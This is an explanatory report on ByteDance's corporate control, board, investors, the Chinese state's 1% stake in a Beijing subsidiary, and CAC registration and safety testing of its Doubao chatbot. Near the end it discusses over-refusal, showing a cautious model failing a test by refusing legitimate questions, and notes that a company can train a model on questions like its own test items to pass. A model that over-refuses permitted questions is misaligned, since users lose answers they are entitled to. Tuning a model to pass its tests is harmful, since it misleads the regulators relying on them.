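# ByteDance's board, its investors and Chinese state oversight of its AI work

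## Who controls ByteDance and who sits on its board

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company that Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded in Beijing in March 2012. It runs the short-video app TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, the news app Toutiao and Doubao, now the most popular chatbot in China. Its Seed division develops the AI models behind Doubao. The company had about 120,000 employees in 2025. It is privately held and has no duty to publish its accounts or board minutes.

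Zhang has voting control of ByteDance, while foreign investment firms own most of the shares and hold most of the board seats. Chinese regulators decide which of the company's products may operate in China. The state also owns 1% of one Beijing subsidiary and has appointed one of that subsidiary's directors. How much each of them can influence ByteDance's AI work depends first on the company's structure.

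### A Cayman parent and its Chinese companies

ByteDance's investors own shares in ByteDance Ltd., a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Most of the Chinese business is in companies that this parent does not fully own. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many online services, so Chinese internet groups with foreign investors commonly use a variable interest entity (VIE), which is a Chinese company that an offshore parent controls through contracts instead of shares.

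In this arrangement, the offshore parent usually sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in China. Chinese citizens, often founders or senior staff, own a second company, which holds the licences that foreigners may not hold. The two companies sign contracts under which the licensed company pays most of its profit to the subsidiary as service fees. Its owners pledge their shares to the subsidiary, give it an option to buy those shares if the law ever allows, and sign over their voting rights. The Cayman parent therefore receives most of the profit and controls the licensed company in practice, although the Chinese citizens legally own it.

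Foreign investors own shares in a Cayman company whose board relies on contracts to direct engineers and servers in China. Those contracts are effective only if Chinese courts and regulators let them stand. Chinese regulators don't need the contracts because they already have jurisdiction over the operating companies.

### Votes and money

Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and has no seat on the parent company's board. According to the 25 March 2025 version of a ByteDance leadership chart by The Information, an American technology news outlet, he also has no executive title but controls the company through super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each. The chart doesn't include his percentage of the votes. Other estimates put it above 50%, but no public filing confirms the number.

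Zhang's economic stake is much smaller. He owned about a quarter of the company in 2021, according to The Standard's *HK IPO dancing to US400b tune*. In a breakdown that has circulated since 2023, investors from outside China hold about 60%, the founders and Chinese investors together hold about 20%, and employees hold the remaining 20%. The figures do not match exactly, but Zhang holds a minority of the shares in both.

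A founder can own a minority of a company's shares and still hold a majority of the votes. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 200, and investors and staff own the other 800, which carry one vote each. The founder has a majority if each of the founder's shares carries more than four votes.

| Votes per founder share | Founder's votes | All other votes | Founder's part of the total |
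|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 56% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 800 | 71% |

At four votes a share, the founder has as many votes as all other shareholders combined, and at more than four the founder has a majority. ByteDance has not published its own ratio. Under Cayman company law, an ordinary shareholder resolution needs more than half the votes cast, while a special resolution, required to change the company's articles or approve a merger, needs two thirds. A holder with 56% of the votes (second row) can therefore pass an ordinary resolution alone but can only block a special one, while a holder with 71% (third row) can pass either. The "over 50%" figure means nobody can outvote Zhang, but it doesn't show whether Zhang can change the articles alone.

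A director from an investment firm can do quite a lot against such a holder inside the boardroom. Each director has one vote there, however many shares their backers hold. Directors see the budget and can question management, and an investor majority on a five-person board could in principle refuse a plan from the chief executive. They also owe their duty to the company as a whole, so they may not simply act as agents of the firms that sent them.

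In most companies, a majority of shareholder votes can remove directors and elect new ones, so a controlling shareholder may replace a board that defies them. Investors guard against this with a shareholders' agreement, which may reserve a board seat for a named firm or require its consent to certain steps, such as issuing shares that rank ahead of its own. Firms that invest in start-ups routinely ask for such terms, and ByteDance's investors very probably have some, though the specific terms are not public.

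### The board since 2021

Zhang left the board in November 2021, about six months after announcing that he would step down as chief executive. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming quits company board*, by Qu and Feng, cited one unnamed person as saying that his seat had gone to Liang, his university roommate and successor as chief executive. ByteDance declined to comment. Two days after the first Chinese reports, *ByteDance Founder Quits Board, Source Says* (Murphy and Ding, 2021) cited company sources as saying that Liang had also become chairman of the board, which then had five members.

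General Atlantic, Susquehanna International Group, Coatue Management and Sequoia China held the other four seats in September 2022, according to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology. TechNode was relaying a South China Morning Post story, in which two unnamed sources said that shareholders had met that week and approved a plan to add four directors, bringing the board to nine. No public list has shown a nine-member board. Lists from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all have five names, so ByteDance either dropped the plan or never filled the seats.

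The next change is better documented. In September 2024 Philippe Laffont, the founder of Coatue, left the board, and the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel replaced him. A ByteDance representative confirmed the change and said Laffont would stay on as a board observer, Feng reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance loses Coatue's Laffont on board, welcomes French entrepreneur Niel*. Observers normally attend meetings without a vote, but the representative did not explain what the role meant here. TechNode noted at the time that Coatue was considering selling its stake, worth billions of dollars, because a stock-market listing had stalled.

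Three of the four outside directors come from large shareholders. Arthur Dantchik co-founded Susquehanna, an American trading firm and an early backer of ByteDance. William (Bill) Ford is chairman and chief executive of General Atlantic, a New York private-equity firm. Neil Shen founded and runs HongShan, the venture-capital firm formerly called Sequoia China. The fourth, Niel, reportedly owned no ByteDance shares when he joined, though since 2018 he has sat on the board of KKR, an American investment firm that owns some.

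Liang, Dantchik, Ford, Niel and Shen are the five names on The Information's March 2025 chart, and listings current in November 2026 show the same five as the board. Four of them are from outside ByteDance's management, including three from firms that have invested in the company. None of the five is a known appointee of the Chinese state.

### Whether Neil Shen has left

Shen probably remains a director, although he is often said to have left ByteDance's board. No dated report of his departure has come to light, either from the company or from a news organisation. ByteDance's website named him as a director when Feng checked it in September 2024, and he also appears in the March 2025 chart and the November 2026 listings. Those listings are second-hand and may not reflect a recent change.

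Some people may believe Shen has left ByteDance's board because he left other posts and his firm changed its name. He quit the board of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security-software company, in 2020. In January 2023 reporters found that he had not won a second term on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national political advisory body, to which he had belonged since 2018. That June Sequoia Capital announced that it would split its American, Chinese and Indian businesses into separate firms. Shen's became HongShan, which still operates in China under that name and calls itself HSG in English. The split may have caused the most confusion, because the name Sequoia disappeared from lists of ByteDance's directors even though Shen remained on the board.

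### What the investors have at stake

Investors in a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange, but they can wait for a listing, find a private buyer, or sell to the company when it offers to buy. At ByteDance, the prospect of a listing has receded twice.

In 2021 ByteDance was considering a listing in the United States or Hong Kong. Zhang decided in late March to postpone it indefinitely, after cyberspace and securities regulators told the company to address data-security risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Standard's *ByteDance abandoned IPO plan after meeting with Chinese officials report says*. A person familiar with the March meetings told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2021), that Zhang did not attend them and that they were part of a regular exchange with regulators. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. They are compatible, since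 Zhang could have postponed the listing because of the regulators' concerns without attending the meetings.

At a meeting in early May 2026, ByteDance's board concluded that a listing was unlikely soon, according to two unnamed people cited in Henny Sender's column for Nikkei Asia. 三言财经's *日经：字节跳动暂不考虑上市，估值有望破万亿美元* (2026) summarised the column in Chinese. A person with direct knowledge of the board's thinking asked why Zhang would list the company when its valuation could only go up, which implies that the decision is Zhang's even though he left the board five years earlier.

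ByteDance has offered to buy back shares from both investors and staff. The latest offer became public on 13 November 2026, when The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* described a letter to shareholders. The Business Times's *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026), citing people who had reviewed the proposal, reported that the company would buy up to $6 billion of shares at $241.35 each. That price values ByteDance at about $400 billion, a fifth more than a year before. ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment. A separate offer to current and former staff had opened on 13 October at the same price, according to an internal letter cited in 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026). In December 2023, ByteDance offered investors about $160 a share, with the company valued at $268 billion, according to The Star's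 *TikTok owner ByteDance offers to buy back US$5 billion* (2023).

ByteDance set the $400 billion valuation itself, and other buyers have reportedly paid more. Sender's column put private trades above $600 billion. *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a contributed column on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, says General Atlantic, Ford's firm, sold shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $550 billion, but it names no source. If the $600 billion is right, an investor who accepts the buyback gets about two thirds of the market price. The $6 billion offer is also small, equal to 1.5% of the company at the $400 billion valuation, or about a fortieth of the value of outside investors' 60% stake. If ByteDance cancels the shares it buys and Zhang sells none, his share of the votes rises slightly with each buyback.

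A request in the same letter reveals more about the investors' power. ByteDance has a deadline by which it must either go public or give outside shareholders the right to sell back their entire stakes. It proposed extending that deadline by four years, to 11 December 2030, so the current one falls in December 2026. At the buyback price, 60% of the company comes to $240 billion, several times its yearly profit, which ByteDance could hardly pay at once. A company whose founder controls the vote would not normally need to propose an extension it could grant itself, so the investors probably hold the right by contract and can probably refuse to give it up.

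ByteDance's accounts offer indirect evidence that its investors hold more than ordinary stock. In April 2026 Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, responded to reports that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025. He said part of the fall came from changes in the cost of preferred shares and staff options under international accounting rules, in remarks reprinted in 金融界's *消息称字节跳动暂不考虑上市，估值有望破万亿美元* (2026). Those rules generally treat preferred shares as a debt when holders can demand their money back, and the debt grows as the company's valuation does. Li's remark does not describe the investors' contracts.

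This is the strongest power that outside shareholders are known to have, and it concerns cash. They could use it to bargain for other things, including a say in how much the company spends on AI, but nobody has reported that they have done so.

### Directors with a second stake, in TikTok's American business

Three of the four outside directors also have links to TikTok's US joint venture, which ByteDance does not control. The venture, completed in January 2026, resulted from a 2024 American law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or see the app banned there. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the venture, while Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX hold 15% each.

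The venture's smaller holders include Vastmere Strategic Investments, an affiliate of Dantchik's Susquehanna; Via Nova, an affiliate of Ford's General Atlantic; and NJJ Capital, Niel's family office. TikTok did not give separate percentages for the three when it announced the venture. Niel had no reported stake in ByteDance when he joined its board, but he now has money in its American offshoot.

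When ByteDance and the venture deal with each other, for instance over the price or terms of technology that ByteDance supplies, a director whose firm has invested in both has a conflict of interest. Boards usually handle this by having the director disclose the conflict and sometimes abstain. The venture gives these investors no added authority over Doubao or Seed, which stayed with ByteDance.

### The board and AI

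ByteDance's AI budget is now large enough that one would expect the board to vote on it. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing capital spending of up to that amount for 2026, more than double the previous year's. It intended to pay for much of this from its roughly $50 billion profit from 2025. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described the company's deliberations, but no public report appears to link the spending to a board decision. The board may have approved the budget privately, since a private company need not announce such decisions, so the outside directors' influence on AI spending can only be inferred.

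There is more evidence of Zhang's own involvement. *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (陈 and 阳, 2026) reports that he has periodically attended reviews by Seed's core technical team since the second half of 2025, and that in July 2026 he told its researchers not to train their models on rivals' outputs. The Business Times cites a Bloomberg report that he also set the team a goal of competing with the leading American laboratories within three years. These are secondhand accounts from inside the company, but several outlets broadly agree that he is close to the AI work and out of daily management.

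The November letter set out a plan to give employees of the AI division 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business alone, which would tie their pay more directly to that business than to the rest of ByteDance. Outside investors hold shares in the whole company, including the AI business, so they would share its gains with those employees. It is not known whether the plan needed the investors' consent.

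TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department in August 2026, at the same level as Seed, Douyin and Flow, the unit that builds AI apps. A department at that level is part of the management under Liang, who is both chief executive and chairman and so can raise its concerns with the board or withhold them. ByteDance has not disclosed whether the directors asked for the department or receive reports from it.

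## The state's 1% stake in a Beijing subsidiary

In April 2021, a Chinese state-owned company bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin and Toutiao. Since then, the state has had the right to name a director at the subsidiary, though it has no known appointee on the parent company's board. The change entered China's company registry on 30 April, but ByteDance did not announce it. The purchase became widely known in August, when The Information reported it from corporate records and unnamed sources. A ByteDance spokesperson then confirmed it, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*.

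A small state holding with special rights is usually called a golden share in English, a term from the British privatisations of the 1980s, when the government kept shares that let it block takeovers. Chinese documents use the term "special management share". *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, a Wall Street Journal article (Wei, 2023), traced the Chinese version to a 2013 reform programme. The shares were originally meant to let the state sell its majority stakes in media companies without entirely losing control. From 2016 officials discussed taking small stakes in private online media companies in return for licences to expand, which was close to the reverse. That year China's media regulator advised state investors to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald.

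### The buyer, the price and the director

The buyer was WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, set up in July 2019. It has three state owners, according to registry data in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. The largest, with 40%, is a subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, oversees that fund together with the finance ministry. A fund under the Beijing municipal government and a company under China Central Television, the state broadcaster, each own 30%.

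WangTouZhongWen paid 2 million yuan, then about $309,000, for its 1% stake. At the same time, the subsidiary raised its registered capital, the sum its owners commit to put into it, from 10 million to 200 million yuan. The state therefore paid one yuan for each yuan of registered capital, with no premium. That price values the whole subsidiary at 200 million yuan, or about $31 million, although it held licences for an app with more than 600 million users.

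The low price suggests that neither side saw the purchase mainly as a financial investment. It may also reflect the VIE structure, since 1% of the profit the subsidiary keeps after paying its fees may not be worth much.

The state's director was Wu Shugang, an official who had spent most of his public career in propaganda since joining the education ministry in 2007. For several years he ran the CAC division that supervises online commentary, and he visited companies to lead study sessions on the Communist Party and Xi Jinping. None of his known jobs were in business or engineering. About a decade before the Financial Times article, he wrote on his personal Weibo account that he wished to "cut off the dog head" of liberal Chinese people with Western values.

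Most accounts list three directors for the subsidiary. The South China Morning Post named four people, with Wu joining chairman Zhang Lidong, editor-in-chief Zhang Fuping and human-resources executive Xiao Jinmei. Chinese registries list directors alongside supervisors and managers, which may explain the extra name. On a board of three, ByteDance's own people could outvote Wu two to one.

### What the stake covers on paper

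The state's 1% stake is in one Chinese subsidiary, and shares in a subsidiary carry no ownership of its parent, ByteDance Ltd., or of the parent's other businesses, such as TikTok. TikTok's *Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), filed in a US appeals court, states that the Chinese government has no ownership stake in ByteDance Ltd., "directly or indirectly". This is fairly strong evidence about ownership, since a false statement to a court can bring penalties, but it doesn't settle whether the state has influence by other means.

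ByteDance has described the stake consistently. In August 2021 it said the subsidiary held some of the licences that some of its Chinese video and information platforms need. TikTok's *Myth vs. Fact*, an undated briefing sheet included in testimony to Maryland's legislature in 2023, describes the state's stake as a common arrangement for companies that run news and information platforms in China, and as having no bearing on business outside the country.

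In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service. Two people briefed on the change told the Financial Times that executives wanted to distance the Chinese operations, and Wu, from the company's global products. The renaming did not change the subsidiary's ownership or its director's powers.

People involved in policy discussions told Wei that the state bought the stake partly because Chinese leaders wanted a say in what happened to TikTok's recommendation algorithm, after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of the app's American business in 2020. This may well have been a motive, but nobody has shown how a minority director of this subsidiary could stop another ByteDance company from selling the algorithm. The state also had a more direct way to control a sale. In August 2020 it had added this kind of recommendation technology to its export controls,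 so selling the algorithm abroad already required a government licence.

### What the state's director can do

ByteDance has not published the subsidiary's charter. The closest published terms are those of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service listed in New York and Hong Kong, which must describe its own golden share to investors. According to Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which reproduces much of its filing with the US securities regulator, WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology invested 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 for 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology. The investor belongs to the same China Internet Investment Fund, and Weibo controls Weimeng by contract. The price was more than five times what the state paid for its 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary.

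WangTouTongDa may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors. It can also veto certain content matters and certain future financings, which the filing does not specify. The state investor is not a party to the contracts through which Weibo controls the other 99%, so Weibo cannot buy the 1% at will, hold it as security or vote it. Weibo still concludes that it controls Weimeng for accounting purposes. The companies it controls by contract, including Weimeng, brought in about 86% of Weibo's revenue in 2025.

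The best evidence on ByteDance is the charter and bylaws that the Financial Times saw. Wei's account relies on unnamed people close to the subsidiary.

| Power of the state's director | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Approve the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief | Bylaws, per the Financial Times |
| Chair the content safety committee or choose its chair | Bylaws, per the Financial Times |
| Call a board meeting, in addition to the quarterly ones | Bylaws, per the Financial Times |
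| Vote on strategy, investment, mergers, use of profits, and the top three executives and their pay | Charter, per the Financial Times; Wei's sources broadly agree |
| Veto content on Douyin and other apps | Unnamed people, per Wei |
| Veto the subsidiary's strategy or mergers | Inference; no published document confirms it |
| Decide matters at ByteDance Ltd. or TikTok | No known document; ByteDance denies it |

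Wu's power over the editor-in-chief is probably his most important. At a Chinese internet company, this person is in effect the chief censor. The Financial Times described Wu as having the right to appoint the editor-in-chief, but the bylaw it quoted requires only his approval, so he can reject candidates but not necessarily choose one. His approval is also required for dismissals, so ByteDance could not remove an editor for being too strict unless Wu, the state's director, agreed.

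None of the quoted bylaws lets the director take down a particular video. The documents are compatible with the content veto that Wei's sources described, which could work through the content safety committee or be an informal understanding. A formal veto is more plausible because the same state fund obtained one at Weibo a year earlier, according to Weibo's filing, but the terms of golden shares vary. Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, said in November 2022 that the state broadcaster with a stake in its business had no veto, according to a Reuters headline cited in *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by Sayari, which sells corporate-ownership data.

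The evidence for a veto over business decisions is weaker. Angela Zhang, a law scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo's parent, Sina, had brought "veto rights over important corporate decisions". Her description fits the veto over some financings at Weibo. At ByteDance, the charter gives the director a vote on strategy and mergers, and the other two directors can outvote him on some issues. The wording leaves open whether other issues need his consent, so he may have a limited business veto, but none is documented.

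It is also unclear how secure these rights are. Under Chinese company law, shareholders with two thirds of the votes can normally amend a company's charter, and ByteDance's side has 99%. The subsidiary's charter or a separate agreement may protect the state's rights from amendment. Even if neither does, ByteDance would be unlikely to remove those rights while the state controls its licences.

ByteDance and its critics disagree mainly about whether state influence at the subsidiary spreads to the rest of the group, and less about the Chinese apps. The company told the Financial Times that the subsidiary had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations", but it did not deny that the state's director has power over content in China. The known documents cover only the subsidiary.

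### Powers the state already had

Regulators could force ByteDance to act even before the state owned part of any known ByteDance company. On 10 April 2018 China's broadcasting regulator closed Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance joke and short-video app with 17 million users. Earlier that month it had ordered Toutiao to deal with obscene and violent content and with video programmes shown without the proper licences. The regulator came across Neihan Duanzi while checking Toutiao's corrections, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on 'dirty jokes' by closing app, WeChat account* (2018).

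The day before, regulators had ordered app stores to temporarily remove Toutiao and several other news apps, Ho reported in *Jokes App Neihan Duanzi Shuttered By China’s Media Regulator For ‘Vulgarity’* (2018). Zhang Yiming, then chief executive, apologised on 11 April for launching a product that "collides with core socialist values". He said the company had expanded faster than its filtering system, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018).

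The regulator did all this without a share or a board seat. Zhang also reportedly postponed a stock-market listing under regulatory pressure, a month before the state bought its 1%. The state probably relied on the same regulatory power to get that stake, since ByteDance says the subsidiary had to accept a special management share to obtain licences for its apps.

The Communist Party also had an organisation inside ByteDance before the purchase. China Digital Times' *Pass Down Red Genes* (2020) collected images of activities by the company's party committee. In September 2020 the US Justice Department argued in a court filing that the party "exercises influence at the company" through this committee. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quoted the filing in a paper reprinted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the record*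 (2023). The department was a litigant defending restrictions on TikTok, and the sentence Frederick quoted gives no example of a decision the committee changed.

Such committees are common in China. The party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three party members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for it to operate. Some firms also give the committee a role in their charters. About 37% of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen had done so by 2022, up from 6% in 2018, according to research by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt that Wei cited. ByteDance is not listed, and it is not publicly known whether any of its charters includes such a clause.

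Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping, the subsidiary's editor-in-chief, as secretary of ByteDance's party committee. If that is correct, a senior party representative was already editor-in-chief before the state's director gained the right to approve who holds that job.

Analysts who spoke to Nikkei Asia in 2021 disagreed about how much the share added. Jeffrey Towson, a former Peking University professor, said that 1% "doesn't change much" because control in Chinese media does not require ownership. Ivan Platonov of the research company EqualOcean said that new technology companies were a "black box" to the state and that regulators would want to supervise them from inside. The closure of Neihan Duanzi supports Towson's view, because it showed that the state could already force ByteDance to drop a product. Platonov's point is about information, since an outside regulator may learn of a product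 only after millions of people use it, while a director can ask about it at a board meeting and object in private.

The stake therefore probably does more to keep the state informed and let it intervene early than to expand what it can ultimately compel. For AI, that advantage is limited to plans that reach this subsidiary's board. Whether those include plans for Doubao depends partly on which ByteDance company runs and registers the chatbot.

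### Whether the stake remains in 2026

The state probably still owns its 1%, but no published corporate record from 2026 confirms this. The most recent dated account is a February 2024 brief from Sayari, which sells Chinese registry data. The brief used that data and identified Wu as the state's appointee, but the shareholders or directors could have changed since then. A current extract from the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, China's official company registry, would show the subsidiary's shareholders and directors.

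There is no known report that the state has sold its stake in the ByteDance subsidiary, and ByteDance still runs Douyin and Toutiao, which need licences. Weibo offers indirect evidence that the state has kept the stake, since Weibo's state investor still held 1% of Weimeng in April 2026, six years after buying in.

It is less certain whether Wu is still the director. In March 2023, Wei described the director at the time, without giving a name, as an official from the CAC bureau that oversees data security and algorithm governance. Wu's earlier CAC post was in online commentary. He may have moved to that bureau, or someone else may have taken the seat and Sayari's information may have been out of date. WangTouZhongWen holds the state's right to name a director, so that right would not end if Wu left.

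## How Chinese regulators oversee ByteDance's algorithms, models and chips

ByteDance cannot offer Doubao to the Chinese public until the CAC, the internet regulator, has accepted its registration. The CAC has this power over every public chatbot in the country, regardless of the state's 1% stake. This power comes from three sets of rules. The 2022 provisions cover algorithms that recommend content. The January 2023 provisions cover "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates text, speech, images or video. Since August 2023, interim measures have covered generative-AI services open to the public.

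These rules require Doubao to go through an algorithm filing, which is mostly paperwork, and a generative-AI registration, a separate review in which officials test the model before launch.

### What ByteDance filed for Douyin and Toutiao

ByteDance's first known filings were for the feeds of its older apps. The 2022 provisions, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), require filings from services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". A mass-market video feed clearly fits that description, as does a public chatbot.

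The provider has 10 working days after launching a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The regulator then checks whether the documents are complete and, if they are, must issue a filing number within 30 working days. Pandaily's *Chinese Cyberspace Watchdog Releases Filing List of Information Service Algorithms* noted that a filing does not mean the regulator endorses the algorithm.

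The CAC published its first list in August 2022, covering 30 algorithms. It included ByteDance's Douyin, Toutiao and the video app Xigua, according to Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*. Douyin was listed only as a personalised-recommendation service. Its rival Kuaishou had also filed the algorithm behind its visual effects, although Douyin offered similar effects.

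Douyin's public entry, translated in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, describes the feed in general terms. The app collects data on the user's device, location and behaviour, such as viewing time, likes and shares. A deep-learning model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each item, and the app then sorts and adjusts the results. To avoid trapping users in an "information cocoon", it adds some content from categories they rarely watch and one random item. The entry contains no code or numerical weights, so a competitor could not rebuild the feed from it.

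Companies give the CAC more information about their algorithms than it publishes. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examines the registry's user manual and identifies fields for the names and sources of training datasets, for whether the inputs include biometric or personal information, and for a security self-assessment. Pekingnology read the same manual and concluded that companies could leave the dataset fields blank. The manual doesn't show the pages on the algorithm's strategy and risks, so outsiders don't know what ByteDance had to enter there.

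Interconnected argued that the CAC now had Douyin's algorithm and, because ByteDance shares technology between its apps, effectively TikTok's as well. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the registry gives officials the algorithms or their code. Their reading is better supported because it is based on the form companies fill in. The CAC can still ask for more during an inspection, when the 2022 provisions oblige companies to provide technical and data support.

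Officials may also struggle to use the information they get. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting with the CAC in which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple language to explain their technology.

### How Doubao got its registration

The deep-synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, according to their official text. They cover the company that offers a service to users and any company that supplies the technology behind it. Both must file, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). A company that runs its own chatbot and also sells the model to other businesses may therefore need two filings for one model, as Baidu has for Ernie. ByteDance affiliates were on the first deep-synthesis list in June 2023, according to TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023).

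Article 17 of the interim measures for generative AI, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, both of which earlier rules already required. In practice, the CAC used the article to build a second, much stricter procedure. The best public account of this procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on Chinese documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

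A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing. It then sends the provincial regulator a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts so that officials, or possibly contractors, can question the model. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

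| | Algorithm filing | Generative-AI registration |
|---|---|---|
| When | Within 10 working days after launch | Before public launch |
| Main check | Whether the documents are complete | How the model answers |
| What the CAC publishes | A short description of the algorithm | Model, filing company, location and number |
| If the regulator is not satisfied | It explains what is missing | The company changes the model and tries again |

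Doubao began external testing on 17 August 2023, two days after the interim measures took effect, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. Its underlying model, Yunque, was among the first eight to get clearance on 31 August, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs*. Doubao had outside users for two weeks before its model was cleared. The CAC may have tolerated a limited trial, but neither the regulator nor ByteDance has explained the gap.

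The next day the CAC published its second list of deep-synthesis filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* describes the list as including authorisation for chatbots, which confuses deep-synthesis filing with generative-AI registration. The CAC released its first public list of generative-AI registrations seven months later, on 2 April 2024, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*.

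Scholars disagree about whether this registration amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Zhang writes that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed support Sheehan's view. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time revising and resubmitting. It is not allowed to launch in the meantime, so for a product like Doubao the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

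The review also covers companies that build on ByteDance's models. A Mercedes-Benz voice assistant that uses Skylark (Yunque in Chinese) passed its own national filing, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes a simpler registration for apps that directly call an already registered model. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed the full procedure and 46 apps or functions completed the simpler one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

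The review process is less clear when ByteDance replaces the model inside Doubao. A company must update its algorithm filing within 10 working days of a change in the filed information, but the rules do not specify how different a new model must be before officials test it again. ByteDance released Doubao-Seed-2.0 in February 2026 (Caixin Global, *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks*, 2026), and neither the company nor the CAC has published an account of how this version was reviewed.

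### Which ByteDance company is responsible

It is unconfirmed whether the company that registered Yunque is the one in which the state holds 1%. News reports on the 2023 clearance named ByteDance or Douyin, which refer to the group rather than a particular legal entity. The CAC's list of generative-AI registrations includes the filing company, so Yunque's entry would show which entity registered it.

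The state's 1% stake is in Beijing Douyin Information Service, but Doubao's research website lists another company, Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, as owner or joint owner of the site's content. That is evidence of who runs the site, but it doesn't show who registered the model, because one company in a group can develop a model that another offers to users.

Which company registered Yunque matters mainly because the state's director sits on the board of Beijing Douyin Information Service. If that company registered the model, it answers to the CAC for it, and the director could ask about it as a board member. If Chuntian Zhiyun registered it, the director has no known formal role in the matter. The CAC has the same powers over Doubao in either case.

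### The safety assessment in numbers

The assessment is based on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would be unlikely to satisfy the regulator.

Each company builds its own banks of test questions, one with at least 500 that the model should refuse and another with at least 500 that it should answer. The company tests the model on 300 questions from each, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

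A larger question bank tests the content of the answers across 31 risk categories. The standard's February 2024 predecessor, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required the bank to hold at least 2,000 questions. Each test had to use at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The current standard appears to keep these figures.

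Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, one of them more cautious than the other.

| Test | Required | Ordinary version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 content questions | At least 900 acceptable answers | 940 | 970 |
| 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 refusals | 288 | 299 |
| 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 refusals | 9 | 24 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

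The cautious version does better on the first two tests but fails because it refuses 8% of the legitimate questions. Under the 2024 document, legitimate questions include ones about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers rather than simply make its chatbot refuse anything political.

A model that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions in the long run would, by luck, reach 285 refusals in a sample of 300 about one time in ten. The company also writes the questions, so it can train the model on similar ones. The officials' own tests are a check on this, but the CAC has not published the questions they use. CSET also questions how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

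### Labels on generated text and video

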